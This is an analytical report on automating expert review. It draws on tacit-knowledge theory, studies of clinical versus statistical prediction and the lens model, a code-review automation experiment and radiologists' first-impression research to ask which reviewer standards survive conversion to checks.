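# What Is Lost When Expert Review Is Turned into Automated Checks

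## What human reviewers do and how their work becomes automated checks

In expert review, someone who knows the field examines a piece of work and decides whether it is good enough. Programmers review each other's code before it enters a shared project, moderators review posts on social media, radiologists review X-rays that a colleague has already read, and annotators review the answers of AI models. Much of this work is now done by checks, which are automatic procedures that accept, reject or score a piece of work in place of a human reviewer. Checks are fast and cheap. AI developers also use them to supply the reward when they train a model, so any standard the check omits is also missing from the training signal.

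In an invented example, a volunteer submits a change to a small open-source library that reads calendar files. The change adds a cache, which stores recent results so the program doesn't have to compute them again. All 1,200 tests pass, the style checker reports no errors, and the library runs slightly faster. The maintainer, who is responsible for the project, declines the change. The maintainer explains that the project had a cache three years ago and dropped it after months of bugs from stale data, and that nobody has complained about speed. When the volunteer asks for more reasons, the maintainer says only that the change "doesn't sit right" with the rest of the code.

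The tests covered none of the maintainer's reasons. A program could enforce a "no caches" rule, but the rule would be crude because it would also block good caches. The remark about fit is harder to turn into a rule. It may be the maintainer's soundest reason, or it may reflect a dislike of unfamiliar code. When an automated check replaces a reviewer, which of the reviewer's standards survive, and which of the lost ones were worth keeping?

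### Tacit knowledge

A tacit standard is one that a reviewer applies but has not stated, and may be unable to state. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, who starts "from the fact that we can know more than we can tell" in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009).

In the usual example, people can pick out an acquaintance's face among thousands but generally cannot say how they do it. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person has "focal" awareness of the whole, such as the face, and "subsidiary" awareness of the many smaller clues they rely on without attending to them. Someone who has only subsidiary awareness of a clue may be unable to identify it afterwards. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the shapes in a radiogram of a lung, and their teacher could not have told them what they eventually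 learn. Polanyi also held that explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, because somebody has to understand a rule and apply it.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought that this lumped several things together. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies without being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and cyclists draw on it when they ride in traffic.

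Relational knowledge stays unspoken for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or there may be what Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls "mismatched saliences", where the person who knows does not realise what the other needs to hear. The story of the old cache is an example of this. Collins illustrates collective knowledge with a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Reviewers make a similar judgment. Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee".

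A standard that no reviewer could state or follow as a rule may still work well as a program. Bicycle riding is a similar case. According to Polanyi's formula for staying upright, a rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human rides by this formula, but Collins has pointed out that a robot with fast enough reactions might.

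The other complication comes from Collins's study of lasers in the 1970s. He visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new design, the TEA laser, and found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone. Success depended partly on the inductance of a particular lead. Early builders made the lead short because they were copying a design that worked, and did not necessarily know that this mattered. Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that this is hard to count as knowledge at all, since apparently nobody knew anything about the lead. The objection seems right, and it makes automating review harder, because some of what keeps work good may be in habits and templates that interviews with reviewers will not reveal.

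### The parts of a reviewer's judgment

Collins sorts knowledge by how hard it is to put into words. Sorting a reviewer's judgment by what it contributes to the verdict is more useful for tracing what a check leaves out. The eight-part division below is this report's own, and the parts overlap.

Reviewers apply criteria, which are separate qualities such as whether the code runs or whether a post contains a threat. They make trade-offs between criteria, sometimes using a trade-off rule, which sets how much of one criterion they may give up for another. They notice what is missing, such as a test for an empty calendar file. They judge warrant, which is whether all or part of a piece of work should exist, however well made it is. The maintainer was judging warrant when remarking that nobody had complained about speed. They also use context, meaning facts outside the item that change the right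 verdict, such as a project's history or a patient's earlier images.

Reviewers also recognize things they cannot put into words. Polanyi (1962) maintains in *Tacit Knowing* that textbook knowledge of a disease's symptoms is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. Reviewers have a related sense of the whole, which they express in an overall judgment without adding up scores on separate criteria. Polanyi describes how the British police had witnesses assemble a suspect's likeness from a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, choosing one set of eyes or lips at a time. The resulting picture could serve only as one clue among others. A rubric is built in much the same way. Polanyi thought that taking a whole apart tends to make people lose sight of it, but deepens their understanding if they then put it back together.

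The eighth part of a reviewer's work is their role in the organisation. A maintainer who declines a volunteer's change also teaches the volunteer something about the project, and is accountable for the decision if it was wrong.

### Three kinds of check

The oldest checks are fixed rules and tests. A test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, and a word filter blocks any post that contains a listed term. These checks automate only the parts of a reviewer's work that someone could state precisely enough for a computer to execute. The programmer does all the interpretation when writing the rule.

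A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, and an LLM judge is a language model that applies a rubric, policy or instruction to a piece of work and returns a verdict. Here the reviewer supplies criteria in ordinary language and the model supplies the reading of them. *Xpertbench*, a set of 1,346 professional tasks for testing language models, is a large recent example. ByteDance's Seed group, in *Xpertbench* (2026), had experts write mostly 15 to 40 checkpoints per task and give each a weight from 1 to 10. An LLM judge marks each checkpoint 1 or 0, and the score is

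S = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where x is the mark and w the weight.

The formula is itself a rigid trade-off rule. Suppose a rubric for code gives 10 points for having no security holes, 5 for clear names and 5 for documentation. A well-documented, clearly named change with a security hole scores 10 out of 20, the same as a secure change with bad names and no documentation. Few maintainers would treat the two alike. The *Xpertbench* experts also label checkpoints as essential, important or optional, but in the published formula, failing even an essential checkpoint loses only that checkpoint's weight.

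The remaining kind of check is a model that developers train on reviewers' past verdicts, such as a classifier trained on posts that moderators removed. Developers do not have to write down the standard, so the model can learn some of what reviewers apply but cannot put into words. It also learns reviewers' mistakes and habits, which the verdicts alone do not distinguish from the standards. In practice, developers also combine kinds of check. *Xpertbench*, for example, gives its judge the rubric and one answer that experts have already marked and explained.

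### From reviewer to check

Engineers have tried before to turn experts' knowledge into rules. MYCIN, a well-known expert system, used if-then rules to reason about infectious diseases. For example, if an organism from the blood was anaerobic, gram-negative and rod-shaped, and had entered through the gut, MYCIN identified it as a bacteroides with a certainty of 0.9. *Knowledge Engineering* (1984), a chapter by MYCIN's builders, describes how they got such rules. The expert proposed some, an engineer entered them and reran old cases, and the expert tried new cases until something went wrong. Then they started again. The builders thought this repetition was unavoidable because the knowledge was "impossible to define as one complete block". Assigning a certainty to a rule was also difficult, and some experts wanted to see similar rules first. A survey of the field's methods, *First generation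 expert systems* (1988), found that builders were often inclined to overvalue textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems.

The conversion of review into a check today has five steps, and something can drop out at each.

Turning expert review into automated checks begins with collecting reviewers' verdicts and reasons. Verdicts are easy to collect, but reasons are lost if nobody wrote them down. The log for the calendar library might contain only the word "closed". The choice of cases also matters. *Xpertbench* kept only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excluded those that relied on subjective preference. This is sensible for a benchmark, which needs scores that people can defend, but it may exclude, before anybody writes a criterion, some of the tasks where experts rely most on tacit standards.

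Next, somebody writes the criteria. For *Xpertbench*, a language model drafted them from the task and an expert's reference answer, and experts then revised the draft. The criteria therefore omit anything that the reference answer lacks and no expert thinks to add. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) are unusually clear about what their criteria omit. They built an LLM judge that marks practice answers for the school-leaving exams of New South Wales, and they distinguish three levels of implicit judgment in marking. The judge fully encodes the level that official documents already contain, such as the definitions of "explain" and "discuss". It only partly encodes the rules of thumb that markers learn from experience, such as how much evidence is enough. It does not automate the third level, in which examiners compare cohorts and adjust the standard over time.

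The criteria must then become testable. Each *Xpertbench* checkpoint has to cover a single requirement that a judge can unambiguously mark true or false. Qualities that depend on how the parts of an answer work together fit badly into this form, and vague words need precise definitions. One exam question asked students to discuss the consequences of a worsening current account deficit. The official glossary lets a student who "discusses" something give points for it, against it, or both, but Xu and colleagues had set their judge to require points on both sides. A student who covered only the negative consequences got 1 mark out of 4 from the judge and all 4 from a human tutor, who called it a model response. Xu and colleagues concede that the judge's fixed reading was incorrect, but add that teachers dispute what "discuss" requires.

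In another case the judge arguably did better. A student's answer was so badly misspelt that the tutor gave it 0 and wrote "Incomprehensible". The judge found two relevant points in it, tax avoidance and environmental damage, and gave 1 mark out of 4 because the student had not explained them. Xu and colleagues side mostly with the judge, since current practice favours looking for what is correct. Legibility may be a fair requirement for an exam answer, but if the tutor was applying it, there was no written threshold, and another tutor might well have set a different one.

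The fourth step is to measure how well the check agrees with reviewers. Suppose a maintainer and a check both judge the same 100 code changes, with these invented results:

| | Maintainer declines | Maintainer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Check accepts | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The check and the maintainer agree on 90 out of 100 changes. If we treat the maintainer's verdicts as correct, the check's sensitivity, the share of bad changes it catches, is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Its specificity, the share of good changes it lets through, is 85 out of 90, or 94%. A check that accepted every change would also agree with the maintainer 90% of the time, but its sensitivity would be zero.

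Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Two unrelated judges who each decline 10% of changes would both decline 1% and both accept 81%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The check that accepts everything gets 0. Kappa does not show what the disagreements are about. The five bad changes that the check accepted might all be well-made features that nobody needed. In that case the check cannot detect whether a change is warranted, but kappa is still 0.44. Agreement with a reviewer also cannot show that a check is better than the reviewer, because every correction of a human error counts as a disagreement. To show that, researchers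 need some other evidence of the truth, such as whether a patient turned out to have cancer.

In published tests, LLM judges still differ considerably from human experts. *Xpertbench* reports that its judge's rate of agreement with experts exceeded its rate of disagreement by 52 percentage points, which means 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if there were no ties. Xu and colleagues used weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. When they gave GPT-5 the syllabus and five marked examples and asked it directly for marks, its weighted kappa with the tutor was 0.64 on 37 questions. Their own staged system, which used explicit criteria, agreed less closely with the tutor. One tutor gave all the human marks and made a few errors under time pressure, so the figure measures how closely GPT-5 imitated that tutor and is only weak evidence of good marking.

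The staged system did better on written justifications. Two other LLM judges compared its justifications with the tutor's, preferring the system's for 26 of the 37 questions and rating the other 11 as ties. However, the criteria for that comparison came from the same official marking principles that were in the system's prompts.

Finally, the organisation removes the reviewer, or keeps one only for overrides. The reviewer's teaching and responsibility are lost unless someone else takes them on. The organisation also loses its supply of new human verdicts, which it would need to find out later whether the standard had moved. The exam judge went live on a study platform in early 2026 and processed 3,166 answers in about five weeks. People overrode 92 of its marks, or 2.91%. Nobody recorded a reason for any of the overrides, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the logs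 whether users agreed with the other marks or just did not revise them.

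## The view that most unwritten judgment is noise

A reviewer's unwritten standards are worth keeping only if they improve the verdicts. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s, and many concluded that what experts add to a formula is mostly noise, or variation in verdicts unrelated to the case. If they are right, turning review into automated checks loses little of value, and the verdicts may even improve.

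### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with a short book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of predicting how a person would turn out from information such as test scores and a case history. In clinical prediction an expert forms an impression from the information, while in statistical prediction a formula combines it, so the same file always produces the same answer. The book covered about 20 studies, and in nearly all of them the formulas did as well as the experts or better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that ten years after the book, Meehl knew of only one study in which the experts did better, and that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg promptly disputed it.

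The evidence has grown a good deal since. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) counted 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. In the full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. Ties are the most common result or close to it, but a tie is still a reason to use the formula if it is cheaper.

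These comparisons mainly test how well experts and formulas combine information. Dawes could find no study in which experts beat a formula when both used the same coded facts, but somebody still had to choose and record those facts. The studies are therefore much more relevant to a reviewer's trade-offs and overall judgment than to context, where the reviewer knows something that nobody coded.

### Models of judges

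Statistical prediction needs records of how past cases turned out, and reviewers often have none. Nobody finds out, for example, whether a declined code change would have caused trouble. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, therefore asked whether a formula built only from a judge's own verdicts could improve on the judge. Developers who train a check on reviewers' past decisions use the same kind of data.

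Goldberg used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each rated 861 psychiatric patients, whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The psychologists saw only 11 scores per patient from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then compared both the psychologist's ratings and this "model" of the psychologist with the diagnoses.

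The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical model's correlation was .31. The gap is small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the psychologist they imitated, and no psychologist did much better than the model. When Goldberg built the models from about 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, the models still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

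Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction lead the same person to rate the same profile differently from one occasion to the next, whereas a weighted sum always gives the same profile the same score. A formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached .44, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached .39, even though the task should have favoured tacit skill. Psychologists at the time believed that the pattern of the whole profile mattered and that adding up single scores would miss it.

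Dawes and a colleague then looked into why such models succeed. For each of five studies they built 10,000 models in which they fixed the direction of each feature's effect in advance but drew its weight at random. They also tried giving every feature the same weight. Dawes lists these average correlations with the true outcome:

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
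|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights copied from the judges, and equal weights did better than either. This reflects worse on the judges than Goldberg's result did. Models of the judges cannot have outperformed them by capturing a fine sense of how much each feature should count, since random weights worked about as well. The judges' useful knowledge was which features matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes advises choosing the right variables and then adding them up.

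This is mostly reassuring for rubric writers, because it suggests that slightly wrong weights do little harm. But it depends on each feature affecting the score in the same direction, whatever the other features are. It also comes from tasks where a strength can reasonably make up for a weakness, as high grades can for a middling test score. Code review doesn't always work this way, because clear names don't make up for a security hole.

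Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the firms and the models of their judgments about 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very lopsided financial ratios, and 72% of the models then beat their officers. A rule that used only the ratio of assets to liabilities was right about 80% of the firms.

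### The lens model equation

A model of a judge leaves out part of what the judge does. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, is a way to measure whether that part was any good. It describes both the outcome and the judge's rating using the same recorded features, or cues.

Call the outcome Yₑ and the judge's rating Yₛ, and rescale both so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Then use regression to find the weighted sum of cues that best fits each one. This splits each into a part M that its model reproduces and a part E that its model misses:

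Yₑ = Mₑ + Eₑ  and  Yₛ = Mₛ + Eₛ.

The judge's accuracy, r, is the correlation between Yₑ and Yₛ. For variables on this scale, that is the average of their product, which multiplies out to four terms:

r = avg(MₑMₛ) + avg(MₑEₛ) + avg(EₑMₛ) + avg(EₑEₛ).

The two middle terms are zero, because what a regression misses is always uncorrelated with the cues, and so with any weighted sum of them. Each remaining term equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of Mₑ is Rₑ, which measures how well the cues predict the outcome, and that of Mₛ is Rₛ, which measures how well they reproduce the judge's ratings. The variances of M and E add up to 1, so the missed parts have standard deviations √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). The result is the lens model equation:

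r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

G is the correlation between the two models, and C is the correlation between what the two models miss.

Replacing the judge with the model of the judge removes Eₛ. This eliminates the last term and the penalty for inconsistency in the first, so the model's accuracy is G·Rₑ. If C is zero, the discarded part of the judge's ratings had no linear relation to the outcome, and dropping it does not reduce accuracy. If C is positive, the judge was using valid information that the weighted sum lacks, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that nobody recorded. The last term therefore measures the valid judgment lost in the conversion.

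In Goldberg's data the averages were G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. The first term is .68 × .46 × .77 ≈ .24, and the last is .08 × .89 × .64 ≈ .05. They add up to .29, which matches the psychologists' .28 apart from rounding. The model's accuracy is .68 × .46 ≈ .31. The conversion gained about .07 by removing inconsistency and lost about .05 of valid judgment, so accuracy rose slightly overall. But about a sixth of the typical psychologist's accuracy came from the part that the model discarded, so that part was not all noise.

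Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. On average, the judges' accuracy was .55, their models' accuracy was .64, and C was only .05. The published 2008 version covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly. Where a paper did not report C, Karelaia and Hogarth often had to assume it was zero, which may make the average too low. Kaufmann and colleagues (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, also criticise earlier meta-analyses in this field for not correcting properly for measurement error.

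Most of the 259 tasks tested novices in a laboratory. In the 27 tasks with expert judges, C averaged .17, against .03 for novices, and the models' advantage shrank from .11 to .01. C was also higher when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves (.13) than when experimenters supplied them (.03). Karelaia and Hogarth infer that judges who found their own cues were using information that the experimenters had left out of the models. Expert review resembles these tasks more than it resembles the average one. For experts, then, the evidence is that a simple model performs about as well as the judge it replaces, which is still a strong argument for the cheaper option but a weaker one than the overall average suggests.

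Another way to remove noise is to average the ratings of several judges. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient, and the combined judge reached .35, better than the typical model and slightly better than a model of the combined judge (.33). Averaging cancels individual lapses and keeps whatever unstated skill the judges share, and C for the combined judge rose to .13. But this method requires 29 people to look at every case.

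### Pathologists' features and overall ratings

An experiment that Hillel Einhorn published in 1972 separates experts' observations from their overall judgments. As Dawes describes it, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The correlations between the overall ratings and survival were near zero, and some were in the wrong direction. The features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a regression.

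The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors. They rated severity, which is not quite the same as forecasting survival, whereas Einhorn fitted the regression to survival times. Even so, an overall severity rating should have some relation to how long patients live.

The doctors were still needed, though, to see the features in the tissue, which takes the kind of trained perception that Polanyi's medical students spent weeks acquiring. Einhorn's result suggests keeping experts to identify the features and replacing their final weighing of them. A rubric does roughly this when a person fills it in. When an LLM judge fills it in, the perception is automated too, and Einhorn's study gives no evidence that this works.

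Denver settled a dispute over police bullets in the same way. In 1974 its police wanted to change to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Each side brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers for their criteria, which were stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the old one and less risk of injury, and the city council accepted it. The overall verdicts for or against a bullet had mixed facts about ballistics with views about policing, and writing down the criteria separated the two.

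### An experiment in code review

Some software engineers hold a similar view of their reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can serve every stated goal of human review at lower cost. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, replies that this treats review as a list of separable functions. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is more cautious. According to Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing the number of incidents or of changes it has to undo.

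Cate Huston (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, tried to find out what a gate of automated checks would catch. Huston, who has managed engineering teams, chose a team with an open-source project that Huston knew well, and deliberately avoided the best team available. Claude models picked out the team's strongest reviewers and collected 4,176 review comments and summaries by twelve of them, written over about 20 months on more than 1,700 proposed changes. One AI agent per reviewer extracted the patterns in what that reviewer flagged. Another agent merged the roughly 300 patterns into 67 themes, and Claude then turned the themes into 57 checks:

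- 11 style rules
- 8 requirements for tests
- 26 automatic scripts and code-analysis rules
- 12 instructions for an AI reviewer, covering judgment calls that no simple script could make

Claude also set aside 16 norms that contributors had disputed at least once, sometimes for good reasons, and recommended against enforcing them automatically.

The agents then applied the checks to about 500 changes that the team had merged since the start of September, using the version of each change that the first reviewer saw. More than half failed at least one check, and the agents found about 700 problems in all. For 71% of these problems, neither the human reviewers nor the team's existing AI review bots had raised the issue in review. Individual reviewers had raised between 0% and 38% of the problems in the changes they reviewed. In 65 cases, a reviewer who had flagged a problem in one change let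 the same problem through in another.

So far this looks like Goldberg's result, in which reviewers have sensible policies but apply them erratically. Huston also asked whether the misses mattered. Claude could trace 345 of the unflagged problems forward, and in 20 cases a later bug fix or reversal touched the same lines. Based on other new code in the same changes, adjusted for size, about 17 such fixes would have happened anyway. Huston read the 20 fixes and found that only about half repaired anything the check had plausibly described.

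Huston concluded that review was partly "enforcing things the team hasn't necessarily agreed to". Every reviewer flagged leftover debugging code, but only half ever raised the most common rule about architecture. A check that enforced that rule every time would be more consistent than the reviewers, but no more correct. If nothing went wrong when reviewers missed a violation, their inconsistency did little harm and the proposed gate would do little good.

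Huston acknowledges that the follow-up was limited. Each change had only 2 to 42 days for a bug to surface. Huston counted only fixes, so the results leave out slower harms, such as those from poor architecture or from dead code that people keep reading for years. The numbers are also small. A count of 20 is compatible with a true average from about 12 to 31, so the misses could have raised the chance of a later fix by some 80% without the comparison showing it.

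The finding that unraised problems were harmless is almost entirely about mechanical matters, which reviewers may be right to neglect. Reviewers and bots together had raised 75% of the judgment problems, but only 32% of the style problems, 14% of the missing tests and 10% of the problems for automatic scripts. The 75% is probably too high, because the agents could see the review history when they looked for problems. At those rates, judgment calls can make up only about a tenth of the unraised problems.

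The experiment also could not detect some of the standards most likely to be tacit. The agents worked from written comments, so they could find only standards that reviewers had put into words. They audited only merged changes, so they would not see a maintainer turn down a well-made but unnecessary feature. The checks left out the 16 disputed norms, where reviewers' judgment may differ most from a rule, for better or worse. A stricter test of whether such standards are noise would be to see if maintainers apply them consistently to code they have already merged.

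### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the standard objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula predicts, from facts such as age and temperament, that a certain professor will probably go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. It is sensible to ignore the formula, which may be excellent but have no term for broken legs. The maintainer who remembered the calendar library's old cache knew a fact of this kind.

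Low values of C do not refute the objection. A broken leg contributes to C because it is something real that the cues leave out, but C is a correlation across all the cases, so a fact that matters in one case out of 500 hardly changes it. Karelaia and Hogarth note the related limit that the lens model implicitly penalises errors in either direction equally. This suits security review poorly, because wrongly accepting a change can do far more harm than wrongly declining one.

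Meehl and others who favour formulas reply that experts see too many exceptions like the broken leg. When experts are free to overrule a formula, they reverse more correct predictions than wrong ones. Suppose a check gives the right yes-or-no verdict in 80 cases out of 100. A reviewer who overrules it in 10 cases picked at random will, on average, reverse 8 correct verdicts and 2 wrong ones. To improve on the check, the reviewer must pick cases where it is wrong more than half the time. The reason for overruling must therefore be more than four times as common among the check's errors as among its correct verdicts. A broken leg easily meets that condition, but a feeling that a change "doesn't sit right" may not, and the reviewer is badly placed to know whether it does.

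According to Dawes, experts overestimate their own judgment because they remember the striking cases a formula got wrong and forget the cases where their own hunches failed. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had outperformed it. Dawes recommends that clinicians write down their predictions in advance and score them later.

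The reply is convincing about overall accuracy, but it doesn't settle what to do when some errors do far more harm than others. If letting a security hole through does 50 times as much harm as turning away a sound change, a reviewer can be wrong in most of the rejections they add and still be worth having. Checking whether a particular reviewer meets even that lower standard requires records of overrides and their outcomes. The exam-marking judge's logs aren't enough, because they give no reasons for overrides. Cancer screening trials come closer, because researchers follow the patients and can find out which readings were right.

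## The view that experts can show what they cannot say

The formulas in Goldberg's and Dawes's studies could use only features that somebody had already named and coded, and left out whatever else the judges knew. A more hopeful view is that developers can keep this knowledge without anyone putting it into words. Experts demonstrate their standards every time they give a verdict, so a model trained on enough verdicts may acquire a standard that no reviewer could write down.

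### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor named the underlying problem in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), where he wanted to explain why computers had replaced people in some work and hardly touched the rest. A programmer has to spell out each step of a task, so computers first took over the tasks whose steps people could state. They made much less progress on tasks people do without being able to say how, such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or recognising a bird from a glimpse.

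Autor saw two ways round the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the task needs little judgment, as they do when they lay out a warehouse to suit robots. Or they can use machine learning, giving a program many labelled examples in which it finds statistical regularities. Autor uses the example of recognising a chair. A definition that requires legs, a seat and a back would exclude some chairs, but a classifier can learn without a definition from many pictures that people have sorted into chairs and other things.

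Autor was unsure how much programs could learn this way. Something is a chair because somebody made it for sitting on, and a program trained on pictures might learn how chairs look without learning what they are for. Language models have since been trained on a great deal of text about what chairs are for, so the example is dated. The worry still applies to warrant, because a reviewer who asks whether a feature should exist is asking about its purpose, and past verdicts may show little about that.

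### Radiologists' first impressions

Breast radiologists provide some of the best evidence that experts can apply a standard they cannot explain. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by Karla Evans and others. Radiologists saw mammograms, some with subtle abnormalities, for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. They rated how abnormal each image was, then marked the location of the abnormality on a blank outline of the breast. Their ratings were better than chance, but they located the abnormalities no better than chance. Evans and the others concluded that the radiologists were responding to some property of the whole image, rather than just happening to look at the right spot.

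Brennan and colleagues then tested whether this impression exists before there is any tumour to see. They showed 200 mammograms, each of a single breast, to 23 specialist readers in Australia and New Zealand. Forty of the images were normal, and the rest came from four other groups of 40. Readers saw each image for half a second, then scored it from 0 (confident that it was normal) to 100 (confident that it was abnormal). For each of these four groups, the researchers calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a reader scores a randomly chosen image from that group above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

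| Images compared with normal ones | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Cancer present | 0.813 |
| Healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other | 0.648 |
| Earlier image, with signs visible in hindsight | 0.642 |
| Earlier image, with no visible signs | 0.555 |

The last row is the most remarkable because the women's cancers only appeared at a later screening, but the effect is very small. A typical reader ranked such an image above a normal one 55.5% of the time, and three of the 23 readers had an AUC below 0.5. With only 40 images in each group, one reader's AUC can easily be off by 0.06 or more, so the pattern across readers is better evidence than any one reader's score. All the readers also saw the same images, so an unlucky selection could have skewed all their scores in the same direction. Brennan and colleagues partly addressed this by dropping the two highest-scoring images, and the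 result was still statistically significant.

This signal is too weak to diagnose cancer, but it shows that experts can have valid information without being able to identify its source. Brennan and colleagues also cite studies of women whom radiologists recalled because something felt wrong, although the radiologists could not locate a cancer. Over the next 3 to 10 years, these women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely as other women to develop large, aggressive cancers. A reviewer's feeling that something "doesn't sit right" is therefore sometimes worth recording.

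Radiologists do not seem to make full use of these impressions in their ordinary work. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2021), 19 radiologists read 60 cases twice, once in a half-second glimpse and once normally. The average AUC was 0.77 for the glimpse and 0.90 for the normal reading. Among the 19 cases with cancer, the two sets of ratings were essentially uncorrelated (0.01). Multiplying each radiologist's two ratings together raised the AUC by about 3% on average.

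They also tried adding radiologists' first impressions to a deep-learning tool for detecting breast cancer. On 80 cases, the tool alone had an AUC of 0.79, the average impression of 53 radiologists had 0.76, and the two combined had 0.88. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test included only 20 cancers and the confidence intervals for the tool (0.63 to 0.89) and the combination (0.79 to 0.94) overlap. Adding a single radiologist's impression, which is much noisier than the average, improved the tool for 34 of the 53 radiologists.

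The tool had learned from examples, yet the radiologists' impressions apparently contained something it lacked. Its developers had first trained it on small patches of mammograms with marked abnormalities, then on whole images. Gandomkar and colleagues argue that it therefore relied mainly on local signs. If so, learning from examples doesn't automatically recover everything an expert perceives, and it matters which of the expert's judgments the developers collect.

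### Predicting the impression

Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, tested whether a program could learn the impression itself. They asked 13 readers to score 4,191 mammograms after seeing each for half a second, and averaged the scores for each image. They then computed 130 statistics from each image, describing the spread of brightness and the relations between neighbouring pixels, and trained a classifier to tell the quarter of images with the highest average scores from the quarter with the lowest.

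The classifier's AUC was 0.79 across all image types, and 0.83 on earlier images with no visible sign of a cancer that appeared later. The most informative statistics included the standard deviation and skewness of brightness, and "cluster shade", a measure of a kind of asymmetry in the texture.

A program may be able to learn a standard that experts cannot state. Experts cannot state it because they have no access to what their perception relies on. Whether a program can learn it depends on the data, and the experts' verdicts need only depend in some regular way on information in the input. The radiologists' impressions met that condition, even though radiologists in the earlier experiment could not say where the abnormality was. The research also partly stated the standard, in terms that no radiologist would have offered in an interview, much as Polanyi's formula does for cycling.

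The result is less impressive as automation. The classifier did not have to classify the middle half of the images, where the impression was neither strong nor weak. Siviengphanom and colleagues had also chosen the 13 readers for their ability to form accurate first impressions, and averaging removed much of the noise from their scores. Organisations copying this approach could not simply pick their most senior people, because the readers' skill was unrelated to their years of experience or the number of mammograms they read each week.

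### Learning from comparisons

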